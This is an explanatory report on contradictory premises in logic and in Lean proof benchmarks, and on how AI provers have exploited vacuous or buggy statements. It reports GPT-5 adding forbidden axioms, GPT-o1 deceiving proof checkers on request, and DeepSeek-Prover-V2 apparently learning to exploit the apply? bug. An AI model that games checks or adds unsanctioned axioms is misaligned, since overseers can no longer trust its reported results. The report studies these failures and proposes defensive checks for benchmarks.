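Mistranslation can make compatible rules contradict each other. Suppose the original rules about Ana's office were "Badge holders may enter the lobby" and "Contractors may not enter the laboratory", and the translator used the same predicate, `mayEnter`, for both rooms. The translated rules then conflict for any contractor who holds a badge. The repair is to translate the sentences again with a separate predicate for each room.

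A translator can also drop a condition. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns about rules without an "if" part. The formula `(= eligibleForParentalLeave true)` makes every user eligible for parental leave, so it contradicts any case in which a user isn't eligible.

Sometimes the translator adds a premise that the text doesn't contain. Ganguly and colleagues describe a problem in which the premises imply that an animal called Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The correct answer is "uncertain", because the text never states that rabbits and squirrels can't be turtles. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model added the premise that they can't and answered "false". The trained version also tried adding such assumptions, but then both "Rockie is a turtle" and its negation gave `unsat`. It tested the enlarged premises alone, got `unsat`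 again, removed its additions and answered "uncertain". Ganguly and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a skill, so it doesn't show how reliably the model catches such mistakes.

Some pipelines add premises because people leave obvious ones out. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) use a language model to propose the missing premises and a solver to check whether the claim then follows. Such a pipeline also needs the consistency test, since a proposed premise that contradicts the text would make any claim follow.

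**A general rule with unstated exceptions.** The translation may be accurate even though no human reader would see a conflict. People often write "badge holders may enter" and expect readers to understand that the contractor rule is an exception. The repair is to write the exception into the first rule:

```
(assert (forall ((p Person))
  (=> (and (badge p) (not (contractor p)))
      (mayEnter p))))
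```

The premises are now consistent, and it follows that Ana may not enter. But the author could have meant that contractors may not enter unless they have a badge. Adding that exception to the second rule also makes the premises consistent, and then Ana may enter. The solver can't determine which repair matches the author's meaning, so someone has to check the text or ask the author.

Legal texts often state which rule takes priority. *LOGicalThought* (2025), a system for reasoning about such texts, instructs its language model to follow those priorities. The model may consider an exception only if its conditions are proven and no stronger opposing exception is proven.

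Sometimes the original text contradicts itself. FOLIO is a benchmark of short stories, each with a conclusion labeled true, false or uncertain. One story has a premise that James works in the lab, followed by a premise that he doesn't. Another includes the premises that anyone with a student job needs to earn money, that Hannah has a student job, and that if she needs to earn money, then she doesn't need to earn money. It follows that Hannah both needs and doesn't need to earn money. An accurate translation preserves these contradictions, so whoever wrote the story has to fix them, and none of the three labels is correct until then.

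In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) found these stories while testing whether AI models cheat when they translate arguments into Lean. They told GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to prove each conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. Both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the prompt. Seven problems had contradictory premises in the source and one had a wrong label. Without those eight, both proofs succeeded for at most four problems with any model and prompt. So the people who wrote the problems caused most of the contradictions in this benchmark.

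The models introduced more contradictions when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms, then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of about 900 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 105 of these cases and judged that GPT-5 had added the conclusion as an axiom in 59 and introduced a contradiction in 12. These figures are approximate, because a manual check of 50 of Claude's judgments found errors in both directions.

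The logician Kurt Gödel left notes for a formal proof that God exists, but his axioms and definitions lead to a contradiction. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo, who began checking the argument by computer in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013), later explained how the contradiction arises. A version by the logician Dana Scott avoids it by adding a clause to one definition.

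The AWS service gives some help in telling the causes apart. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckImpossibleFinding*, its report lists the contradicting rules. A separate warning flags logical problems already in the translation before the service applies any rules.

### Gandolfi's experiment with probability problems

Assumptions about probability can contradict each other in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose two machines fail independently, each with the same probability, and the chance that exactly one fails is 0.6. These assumptions can't all be true, because if each machine fails with probability x, the chance that exactly one fails is 2x(1 − x), which is never more than 0.5.

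In *How LLMs could Fool a Proof Checker*, the mathematician Alberto Gandolfi used elementary probability problems to test an AI model, GPT-o1, and two proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq). In most of the test, the problems had contradictory assumptions, and Gandolfi asked for a proof of one consequence and then for a proof of a conflicting one, either in the same chat or file or in a new one. In some cases Gandolfi also explicitly raised the possibility of a contradiction.

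These are the results for GPT-o1. A dash means the test did not apply, usually because the model had already detected the contradiction. The second column gives the number of basic events or variables.

| Example | Size | First proof | Opposite proof, same chat | Opposite proof, new chat | After a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | flagged | – | flagged | – |
| 2 | 2 | flagged | – | flagged | – |
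| 3 | 2 | missed | flagged | missed | flagged |
| 4 | 3 | missed | flagged | missed | flagged |
| 5 | 4 | missed | flagged | flagged | – |
| 6 | 5 | varied | varied | varied | flagged |
| 13 | 2 | flagged | – | flagged | – |

Without being told to look for contradictions, GPT-o1 detected the simpler ones and missed most of the harder ones. It detected those in examples 3, 4 and 5 when asked to prove the opposite conclusion in the same chat, where its first proof was still visible. In a new chat it missed two of the three. Warning it about possible contradictions helped even more, bringing it to about the level of human experts, according to Gandolfi. Gandolfi also used five consistent problems to test for false alarms.

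When Isabelle and Coq only had to verify a finished proof, they flagged none of the contradictions, as expected. When they also had to justify proof steps, they occasionally flagged one. Isabelle missed every contradiction in the standard version of the test, but in examples 4, 5 and 6 its result for the opposite proof in the same file changed with how much of the proof it had to find. When the task was to look for a contradiction, Coq found four, two of them only under some versions of the request.

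Gandolfi then instructed GPT-o1 to deceive the proof checkers. It produced a contradictory set of assumptions, two opposite conclusions and code to prove each. Isabelle and Coq certified both conclusions. The experiment shows that the model could do this on request, and newer models are much more capable, but it doesn't show whether models do it unprompted. When Kim and colleagues let models write the axioms and the proof together, they found no systematic cheating, even with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't prove what the prompt demanded.

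Gandolfi suggests that people supervise the assumptions for as long as possible and use several proof assistants with different logical foundations. Using several proof assistants had "some moderate success" in the experiments. It can help if one program's automation happens to find the contradiction, but Isabelle and Coq both allow anything to be proved from contradictory assumptions, so agreement between them is no evidence that the assumptions are consistent. Gandolfi's remaining proposal, an automatic consistency check, is more promising for problems of this kind.

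### Deciding consistency by cylindrical decomposition

Gandolfi's problems concern finitely many events or random quantities, so their assumptions can become polynomial equations and inequalities. The assumptions are consistent if some real numbers satisfy all of them. A method called cylindrical decomposition can always settle this, given enough time. For the two machines, it works like this:

1. Write the assumptions as conditions on x: x ≥ 0, x ≤ 1 and 2x(1 − x) = 0.6.
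2. Find where the expressions x, 1 − x and 2x(1 − x) − 0.6 equal zero. The first does so at 0, the second at 1, and the third nowhere.
3. Cut the number line at these points. This gives five pieces: the numbers below 0, 0 itself, the numbers between 0 and 1, 1 itself, and the numbers above 1. No expression changes sign within a piece.
4. Test one number from each piece, such as −1, 0, ½, 1 and 2. If one number fails a condition, so does the rest of its piece.

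None of the five numbers satisfies all three conditions, so the assumptions are contradictory. If the chance that exactly one machine fails were 0.4 instead, the third expression would equal zero near x = 0.28 and x = 0.72. Either point would satisfy every condition and so be a witness.

When there are several variables, the method eliminates them one at a time until only one is left. It cuts the line for that variable into pieces, then adds the other variables back, stacking new pieces above each old one in a kind of cylinder. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

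Gandolfi ran the method in Mathematica, and it detected the contradiction in seven of the eight examples, including one that GPT-o1 had written. Six of these took between 0.9 and 24.5 milliseconds, and example 5, which has four events or variables, took 43.6. Example 6, which has five, ran for more than 10⁶ milliseconds (about 17 minutes) without a result. After Gandolfi rewrote it with a single variable, the method found the contradiction in 1.2 milliseconds. GPT-o1 had also found this contradiction after a prompt, so the two approaches can complement each other.

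A completed run gives a definite answer either way, but the method works only for conditions on real numbers. It can't handle claims about all natural numbers, such as the one about divisor sums in `algebra_56552`.

Gandolfi (2015) had already argued in *Probability and Hilbert's VI problem* that people should look for a probability model that satisfies all their assumptions before deriving anything from them. Gandolfi attributes some of the risk of contradiction to the way people use independence. Textbooks define it as a property that events may or may not have, but in applications people assume it, often without checking that it is consistent with their other assumptions. Gandolfi also proves that, for finitely many events, assumptions are contradictory exactly when someone who believes them would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, provided the events can be repeated.

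### Refuting a step in a written proof

A contradiction can also help to find mistakes in a written proof. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* uses one in its system Pistis, which translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into Lean:

1. A language model splits the written proof into steps that each make one claim, and translates each claim into Lean. A human expert or another model checks the translations.
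2. An AI prover tries to prove the claims in order, using the axioms of geometry, the theorem's hypotheses and the earlier claims.
3. If it can't prove a claim, it can try to refute it, for example by proving its negation from the axioms and hypotheses.

In one test, an AI claimed in a proof about isosceles triangles that a certain angle was a right angle. Pistis proved from the same premises that it wasn't. Assuming the premises are consistent, they can't imply both, so the AI's proof must be wrong.

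Pistis has to assume that a theorem's hypotheses are consistent, because contradictory hypotheses would let it refute even correct claims. The assumption is safe for the theorem about isosceles triangles, because such triangles exist. It would be riskier for an AI-written theorem with a long list of conditions.

The assumption also fails inside a proof by contradiction. To prove that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides, Euclid supposes that one of these sides is longer and derives an absurdity. The premises contradict each other from that point on, as Euclid intended. A prover could therefore refute any later step, even a sound one, so a refutation there is not evidence of a mistake.

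Most of the problems Pistis found in the *Elements* were gaps, not contradictions. In 92 propositions, it marked 33 assumptions that automatic tactics couldn't justify, 17 other missing steps and two wrong citations in the English translation. One of the missing steps is a whole case. A theorem about two lines that cross inside a circle covers the cases where both or neither pass through the center, but omits the case where only one does.

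### Reasoning with contradictory premises

Rejecting contradictory premises can discard conclusions that don't depend on the contradiction. If a large collection of rules contains one conflict, a solver can't answer any question that brings in the conflict until someone resolves it. Suppose a text about Ana also mentions Bob, an employee who isn't a contractor and has a badge. The rules clearly allow Bob to enter, but a solver that tests the premises first will reject the whole text because the premises about Ana conflict.

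Logicians have developed several ways to keep the useful conclusions when premises contradict each other, but all of them also remove a warning that the premises may be wrong. If the contradiction came from a mistranslation, the system will keep reasoning from the wrong rules, so it should still report the contradiction.

**Maximal consistent subsets.** This method removes as few premises as possible to make the rest consistent, does so in every possible way, and accepts only what follows each time. Any two of Ana's three premises are consistent, so there are three such subsets:

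- The two rules without the facts about Ana imply neither that Ana may enter nor that Ana may not.
- The badge rule and the facts imply that Ana may enter.
- The contractor rule and the facts imply that Ana may not enter.

The method therefore doesn't answer the question. It doesn't even derive that Ana is a contractor, because the first subset omits that fact. Most users would keep all the facts and let the method drop only rules, which leaves the second and third subsets.

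The method no longer accepts that Bob may enter, which follows from the badge rule, because one subset drops that rule. Splitting each rule into separate rules for Ana and Bob restores this conclusion, because the method can then drop the badge rule for Ana alone. But the answer now depends on how someone divided the text into premises, even though the meaning is the same. The number of subsets can also grow exponentially with the number of conflicts.

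A paraconsistent logic blocks explosion by changing the rules of inference. One version has three truth values: true, false, and both. It accepts a statement whose value is true or both, and it rejects "If P then Q" only when P is accepted and Q is simply false.

In this logic, Ana's premises are all acceptable if "Ana may enter" has the value "both". The premises then imply that Ana may enter and also that she may not. They don't imply that Ana owns the building, because that statement can be simply false while all the premises are acceptable. Bob may enter, and the premises don't imply that he may not.

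Avoiding explosion this way weakens the logic even where the premises don't conflict. Q no longer follows from "P or Q" and "not P", because P might be both true and false. That inference is the last step in the usual argument for explosion, but people also use it every day. If Ana's badge is at the desk or in the car, and it isn't at the desk, we can't conclude in this logic that it is in the car. When the premises do conflict, Ana still gets no usable instruction, because both answers follow from them. Lean also has explosion built in, so a user would have to define the weaker logic inside Lean or use another program.

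*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) combines such a logic with a language model, which supplies the truth values of basic claims. The model assesses the evidence for and against each claim separately, so it can also report that it has neither. The logic can still work when the model's answers conflict. A remaining weakness is that these answers depend on how the system puts each formula into words.

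**Argumentation frameworks.** This method builds separate arguments from the premises and records which ones attack each other. Each argument must use consistent premises, or there would be an argument for everything. Ana's case gives two:

- Ana has a badge and badge holders may enter, so Ana may enter.
- Ana is a contractor and contractors may not enter, so Ana may not enter.

The two arguments about Ana's entry attack each other because their conclusions conflict. A cautious version of the method accepts the arguments that have no attacker, discards those that they defeat, and repeats. It accepts the argument that Bob may enter, which has no attacker, but neither conclusion about Ana. A bolder version lists each set of arguments that do not attack one another and that counter every attack from outside the set. It presents "Ana may enter" and "Ana may not enter" as alternative positions.

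If the contractor rule takes priority, only the second argument's attack succeeds, and the method concludes that Ana may not enter. But someone has to choose that priority, just as someone had to choose the exception when repairing the rules. The method also lacks a guarantee of standard logic, that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after more are added. A new rule that bars everyone from entering on Sundays could defeat the argument for Bob, so a certificate for Bob's entry is valid only for the premises known at the time.

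## How AI provers have used contradictory benchmark statements

An AI prover's score on a benchmark is usually the share of statements for which it produces a proof that Lean accepts. Vacuous statements count as much as any others, so a prover can get credit for a competition problem by deriving a contradiction from a translation mistake. Two such proofs are well documented, one in miniF2F and one in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, produced both, and one Lean user suggested that its training might have taught it to exploit flawed statements.

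### The fourth root of 11

Let a be the fourth root of 11. In the miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275`, a^(3x − 3) = 1/5 and the goal is to find a^(6x + 2). Since 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8 and a⁸ = 11² = 121, the answer is (1/5)² · a⁸ = 121/25.

Here is the Lean version, with a proof that Thomas Zhu gave in the discussion of ProverBench that Rute started:

```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
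    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by
  norm_num at h
```

1. Nothing marks the exponent 1/4 as a real number, so Lean divides natural numbers and gets 0.
2. 11⁰ is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the left side of `h` equals 1.
3. The hypothesis therefore says that 1 = 1/5. The tactic `norm_num` reduces this to False, which proves the theorem.

Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved the statement using `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with False. Kimina-Prover, a model from the AI company Moonshot and the non-profit Numina, had not solved it.

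The same mistake turns the conclusion into 1 = 121/25. This is false for every x, so the only way to prove the theorem is to derive a contradiction from `h`. A prover that tried to follow the textbook solution would have failed.

Writing the exponent as `(1 / 4 : ℝ)` repairs both lines. The hypothesis then holds when x is about 0.105, and the short calculation above proves the conclusion. The AI company Harmonic had already fixed the problem in its own edition of miniF2F, but the Kimina team's edition still had the error. The team accepted Zhu's correction on the day Zhu reported it.

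### A word with period zero

Problem C6 from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder. It concerns an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b whose smallest period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. The task is to prove that at least n nonempty words are ubiquitous.

In CombiBench's Lean version, W gives the letter at each integer position, and this hypothesis was supposed to make N the smallest period:

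```
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. The problem requires n to be positive, so 2ⁿ is at least 2 and N is at least 3.
2. That makes 0 smaller than N, so `hW'` implies that 0 is not a period of W.
3. But shifting a word by 0 positions leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that follows these steps and then uses `exfalso`, but don't name the model. In the online discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), Rute noted that DeepSeek had revised its paper and now gave its own model's use of this inconsistency as an example. Changing the condition to 0 < N' < N repairs the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected it.

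Unlike `mathd_algebra_275`, this statement can also be proved without using the contradiction. The faulty hypothesis includes the correct one and adds the impossible claim about 0, so a formal solution of the olympiad problem would also prove the Lean version, though it would be far longer than a proof from the contradiction. Joseph Myers, who has formalized olympiad solutions, wrote in the discussion *CombiBench* (Liu, 2025) that even a moderately hard combinatorics problem can take 1,000 lines of Lean or more.

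Rute found another contradictory statement in CombiBench by reading it. The problem, from the 2015 Baltic Way competition, assumes that the members of a board are all connected to one another in a graph, and asks for a proof that the whole graph splits into two groups with the same property. The Lean version required each person to be connected to everyone in the group, including themselves. Lean's simple graphs never connect a vertex to itself, so the hypothesis was contradictory and the conclusion was impossible. As with the fourth root of 11, the statement could be proved only by explosion. Rute wondered whether a good AI prover would find such a proof, but the benchmark's creators corrected the statement the same day.

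Similar mistakes have occurred with research problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention vacuous hypotheses among the errors that came to light when Harmonic's prover Aristotle worked on Erdős problems. They don't identify the statements, so it is hard to tell how closely these cases resemble the two above. Aristotle also solved a version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős intended, which is a different fault from a contradiction.

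### Did training teach the model to look for flaws?

Zhu suggested that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning. Both proofs depend on a flaw in the statement, but it is less clear that training made the model more likely to search for such flaws. Neither proof shows that the model recognized a translation mistake and deliberately used it.

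The training method makes Zhu's suggestion plausible. According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), the model's technical report, each round of training used 256 problems, with 32 candidate proofs for each. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. Training then made the model more likely to write proofs like the higher-scoring ones. If one of the 32 attempts at a vacuous statement finds the contradiction, and the other 31 try to solve the intended problem and fail, the model learns from the attempt that found the contradiction.

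DeepSeek also limited this stage to challenging problems that an earlier version of the model could solve. This removes false statements, since they have no proof, but keeps vacuous statements whose contradiction the earlier model could sometimes find. How much the model learned from such statements depends on how many remained in the training set.

The simpler explanation is that a prover searches for any proof that Lean will accept, and a contradiction is often the easiest one to find. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 doesn't always find the shortest proof, although the search is sometimes described that way. The larger version wrote an average of about 6,750 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each miniF2F problem when it reasoned step by step, and Floris van Doorn posted part of a proof that established the same facts several times. Short derivations are still more likely to pass the checker, even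 if the model isn't biased toward them, because they offer fewer chances to make a mistake.

The proof of `mathd_algebra_275` is weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. Simplifying a hypothesis is a routine first step, and here it immediately produces False. No other proof existed, either. Kimina-Prover's failure doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because its developers also trained it with reinforcement learning.

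Ordinary proofs also use `exfalso`. In the discussion about DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Deming Xu asked the model to prove that x = 2 is the only real solution of x³ = 8. Its proof factors x³ − 8 into (x − 2)(x² + 2x + 4) and considers each factor. The second factor can't be zero, so the model derives False in that case and uses `exfalso`. The theorem's hypothesis is still satisfiable.

The proof of C6 is better evidence that the model had found a flaw, because the model had to choose 0 and see that the hypothesis fails there. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print the proof with comments explaining the contradiction, though it isn't clear whether the model or the researchers wrote them. But trying small values is also a normal way to use a hypothesis about all numbers below N, and one proof can't show that a model tries them more often when it suspects a mistake.

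### A clearer case of learned cheating

There is stronger evidence that the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned to use the `apply?` bug, which let unfinished proofs pass in older versions of Lean. This fault is different, since the proofs were invalid and the statements could be fine, but it gives an idea of what a learned habit looks like.

On PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, the small model appeared to solve 13 problems that the large model couldn't. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* originally presented this as a skill the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning. It noted that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set to a natural number, while the large model did not.

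Zhu at first thought it was a coincidence that this function appeared together with `apply?`. Further tests showed that `Cardinal.toNat` caused an error that stopped Lean from adding the theorem, and that `apply?` kept Lean from reporting the error. Zhu then withdrew much of the earlier argument and concluded that the model had probably discovered the bug. DeepSeek's revised paper acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems.

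The PutnamBench evidence is persuasive because the same odd combination appeared repeatedly where it had no mathematical purpose. By contrast, Xu found `apply?` in only one of the 439 miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had released. The evidence about contradictory hypotheses is more like that single file than the repeated pattern in PutnamBench.

### How to tell a habit from an ordinary search

Several experiments could show whether reinforcement learning makes a prover look for contradictory hypotheses:

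- **Compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.** Give both versions theorems with planted contradictions. The later version will probably be better at proofs in general, so both should also get theorems that openly ask for a proof of False from the same hypotheses. If the improvement is larger when the contradiction is hidden, the model has learned to look for it.
- **Change the training data.** Train two copies of the model, one on a set that includes vacuous statements and one on a set without them. If only the first copy starts checking hypotheses for contradictions, the vacuous statements taught it to do so.
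- **Make the honest proof easier.** A theorem can assume x < y and y < x and conclude x < y + 1, which follows directly from x < y. An ordinary search should often find the direct proof. A model that regularly derives False instead has a preference for contradictions.
- **Look at theorems with consistent hypotheses.** A model with a habit of looking for contradictions should also look for them where there are none, so its failed attempts should contain unsuccessful efforts to derive False.

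None of these experiments would show that the model has detected a mistranslation. A researcher could study that by giving the model the original problem and letting it report a mismatch without losing reward. In the Kimina team's edition of miniF2F, a comment above `mathd_algebra_275` contains the original problem, so a model could in principle detect the discrepancy. But under DeepSeek's reward rule, correctly reporting the mistake would have earned 0, while the proof by contradiction earned 1.

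Whether the model has such a habit makes no difference when judging a single proof, but it matters for predicting what will happen as provers improve. Stronger provers will find more contradictions even through ordinary search, and a learned habit would increase the number further.

### How common contradictory statements are

None of these audits reports how many statements are strictly vacuous, although two large ones give some idea of the limits on that number. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checkers reported 4,833 findings in 10,318 problems, where a problem is counted once for each version that includes it. Most of the findings are warnings, for example about a denominator that might be zero. The researchers examined 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real.

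Of the 4,833 findings, only 398 came with a machine-checked certificate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe these as certificates that a statement is unprovable or vacuous, but some must only report an added axiom, because ProverBench has 208 certified findings but just 171 findings about anything other than axioms.

If the certified findings include every axiom and every counterexample, subtracting those leaves an upper limit for the vacuous theorems that the checkers found:

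| Benchmark | Problems | All findings | Certified | Axioms | Counterexamples | Certified, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 0 | 55 | 86 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 199 | 5 | 4 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| miniF2F, Yang's current version | 488 | 135 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All 13 versions | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 | 199 | 79 | 120 |

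The last column can include other certified faults, so the checkers found vacuous theorems in at most 86 of FormalMATH's problems, or about 1.5%. They found none in the listed versions of ProofNet and CombiBench. The column leaves out problems whose added axioms contradict each other, like the ProverBench file about the function T, because the checkers count those problems under axioms.

The true number of vacuous theorems could be much higher. *Ground False* (An et al., 2026) examined 367 ProofNet statements using Lean proofs, a language model and human reviewers, and found that 104 of them (28%) were false. The automatic checkers had found only five counterexamples in almost the same set. Checkers that miss so many false statements probably miss many vacuous ones too.

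An and colleagues found another 100 statements that were not false but didn't match the original exercise, for a total of 204 unfaithful statements, or 56%. A vacuous statement is true, so any vacuous mistranslations would be among those 100. The rest could be too weak or about something else. In six other benchmarks, 4.8% to 60% of the statements were unfaithful. An and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the creators selected and reviewed the problems.

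### The effect on scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested how much such defects change a prover's score. They took the 20 unprovable statements that they had corrected by hand, which came from four datasets, and ran two provers on both versions:

| Prover | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

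The faults lowered the scores because impossible problems counted toward the total. DeepSeek's model lost only three problems this way and Kimina's only two, since the provers couldn't solve most of the corrected versions either. But in the version of ProofNet that An and colleagues examined, 104 of the 367 statements were false, so no prover could legitimately score above 72%.

The experiment doesn't measure how much vacuous statements raise scores, because a vacuous statement is provable and would not have qualified. To measure that, someone would have to collect vacuous statements that a prover had solved, correct them, and count how many it could no longer solve. A vacuous statement doesn't necessarily inflate the score. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved all 70 of the miniF2F test problems in the same algebra category as `mathd_algebra_275`, so it could probably have solved the corrected version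 too. C6 is far harder and probably would not have been solved without the contradiction.

George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked the 49 proofs that DeepSeek submitted and found two statements with mistakes that made them much too easy. Given the corrected versions, DeepSeek scored 47 out of 657. Tsoukalas didn't say that the two statements had contradictory hypotheses, so the statements may only have been too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found that provers scored lower on ProofNet after overly weak statements were corrected. False statements lower scores and weak or vacuous ones raise them, so the two effects can partly cancel out.

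A single vacuous statement matters more when a prover solves few problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 217 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, and without its proof of `mathd_algebra_275` its score would fall only from 88.9% to 88.5%. On CombiBench it solved 12 of 100 problems, so one vacuous statement would account for a twelfth of its successes. Myers thought AI provers had likely solved some CombiBench problems only because mistakes made them much easier, which would probably invalidate the leaderboard.

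Contradictory statements can also distort comparisons between provers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 20 more miniF2F test problems than Kimina-Prover. The 20 may include `mathd_algebra_275`, which counted as solved for DeepSeek although its proof did not involve the fourth root of 11.

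## Putting the checks into benchmarks, training and the acceptance of AI proofs

A one-line refutation test would have exposed the contradiction in `mathd_algebra_275`, the problem about the fourth root of 11, before anyone scored a prover on it. Benchmark authors, teams that train provers and readers of finished proofs can all use such tests, but in a different order:

| | Benchmark author | Team training a prover | Reader of a finished proof |
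|---|---|---|---|
| First test | Refutation test with fixed tactics | Refutation test with the prover itself | Goal-independence test on the main theorem |
| Cost | Computer time, no AI calls | Part of the prover's running time | One more run of Lean |
| Hit | Correct the statement and repeat every test | Remove or relabel the statement | Treat the theorem as vacuous and ask for a correction |
| Pass | Write a witness theorem | Keep the statement, and test each proof that Lean accepts | Apply the theorem to a familiar example |
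| Timeout | Plug in values such as 0 and 1, then try an AI prover | Keep the statement, marked as undecided | Raise the time limit |

A hit means the test found a contradiction, and a pass means it finished without finding one. The difference between a pass and a timeout affects what to do next. *SeQLean* (2026), which uses Lean to prove that two database queries are equivalent, records the two separately. More time might be enough if the time limit interrupted the search, but if the tactic has tried every strategy it has, only a stronger method could help.

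An AI prover never runs out of strategies in this sense, because it may succeed on the 33rd attempt after failing 32 times. Its failures therefore count as timeouts, and any report of a failure should include the number of attempts.

### Releasing a benchmark

Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose these rules for releasing a benchmark:

- Declare no axioms, either in the problem files or in anything they import.
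- Mark unproved problems with the keyword `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`.
- Turn off automatic variables, so that a misspelled name causes an error.
- State which versions of Lean and Mathlib the benchmark is for.
- Run basic checks for traps such as division by zero and truncated subtraction.
- Check that each statement covers every part of the original problem.

The second rule closes a loophole. Later code can cite a theorem that has `sorry` in place of a proof, so a prover in training could earn rewards that way unless the evaluation runs an axiom report. With `proof_wanted`, Lean checks that the statement makes sense and then discards it, so no later code can cite it:

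```
proof_wanted algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, 0 < n → ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, 0 < n → n ∣ a n
```

This also means that nobody can test the theorem by applying it to an example. An author should therefore run such tests on a version with `sorry` and switch to `proof_wanted` for the release.

Pinning the version matters because a Lean file can behave differently after an update. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that two of the 26 AI-written Lean files behind one website's claims no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0. For one short theorem, Lean listed two axioms in version 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0, although nobody had edited the file. Updates can also change definitions, which could make consistent hypotheses contradictory, so an author should repeat the tests after each update.

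The original, contradictory version of `algebra_56552` contains no axioms or undeclared variables, so most of these rules would not have caught it. Publishing a witness theorem with each problem would give users much better evidence that the premises can be satisfied. For many competition problems, the proof of this theorem takes a line or two. Where it would be as hard as the problem itself, the problem's author can state that no witness is available.

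People should also review the statements before a prover starts work on them. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, an AI agent missed three false statements in several rounds of review. It kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking a statement when its proof stays unfinished for a long time. A surprisingly easy proof is also a warning sign, because the statement may be vacuous.

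Lean's public leaderboard, lean-eval, reviews each new problem before adding it to a future release. Problems with a published solution are preferred, and the solution gives reviewers an idea of how long a proof should be. The leaderboard checks submitted solutions with comparator, which doesn't test the hypotheses, so reviewers have to catch any contradictory ones.

### Repaired releases and old scores

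Several benchmarks now have corrected versions. *Ground False* released ProofNet-Verified after its audit of ProofNet, and miniF2F has several competing corrected versions. Scores on different versions of a benchmark are not comparable, because repairs can make a problem easier or harder.

Suppose a benchmark of 100 problems contains ten false statements and five vacuous ones. A prover solves 50 problems, including all five vacuous ones. After all 15 are repaired, it solves four of the ten that were false and only one of the five that were vacuous. It has gained four problems and lost four, so its score is still 50 even though eight results have changed.

 

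The same label can also refer to different theorems. In one edition of miniF2F, problem 2 of the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad assumes √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2 and concludes that x < 1 − √31/8. In the edition from the AI company Harmonic, the whole left side of the hypothesis is under another square root, and the bound is 1 − √127/32. Both theorems are true, but they need separate proofs.

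Comparing two provers fairly requires running both on the same edition of the benchmark. If the older prover is no longer available, researchers can compare results on the statements that didn't change. They can also check its saved proofs against the repaired statements, where a proof that relied on a contradiction will usually fail. If the older prover failed on an original statement, that doesn't show whether it could prove the repaired version.

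### What language-model reviewers add

Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to find six types of error in 92 problems, many with known faults. These are the results for models that reasoned before answering:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 on formalization errors | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 15 cents |
| Gemini Flash | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 9 cents |
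| GPT-5.2 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 7 cents |

The models found most of the real errors, but at least seven in ten of their flags were wrong. The F1 score combines recall, the share of real errors flagged, with precision, the share of flags that were right, and is high only if both are high. All three models scored below 0.2 on formalization errors, which include contradictory premises, wrong connectives and missing parts of the goal. There is no separate figure for contradictions.

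Precision was low partly because the scoring gave no credit when a model detected a real fault but assigned it to the wrong category. These models are also several generations old.

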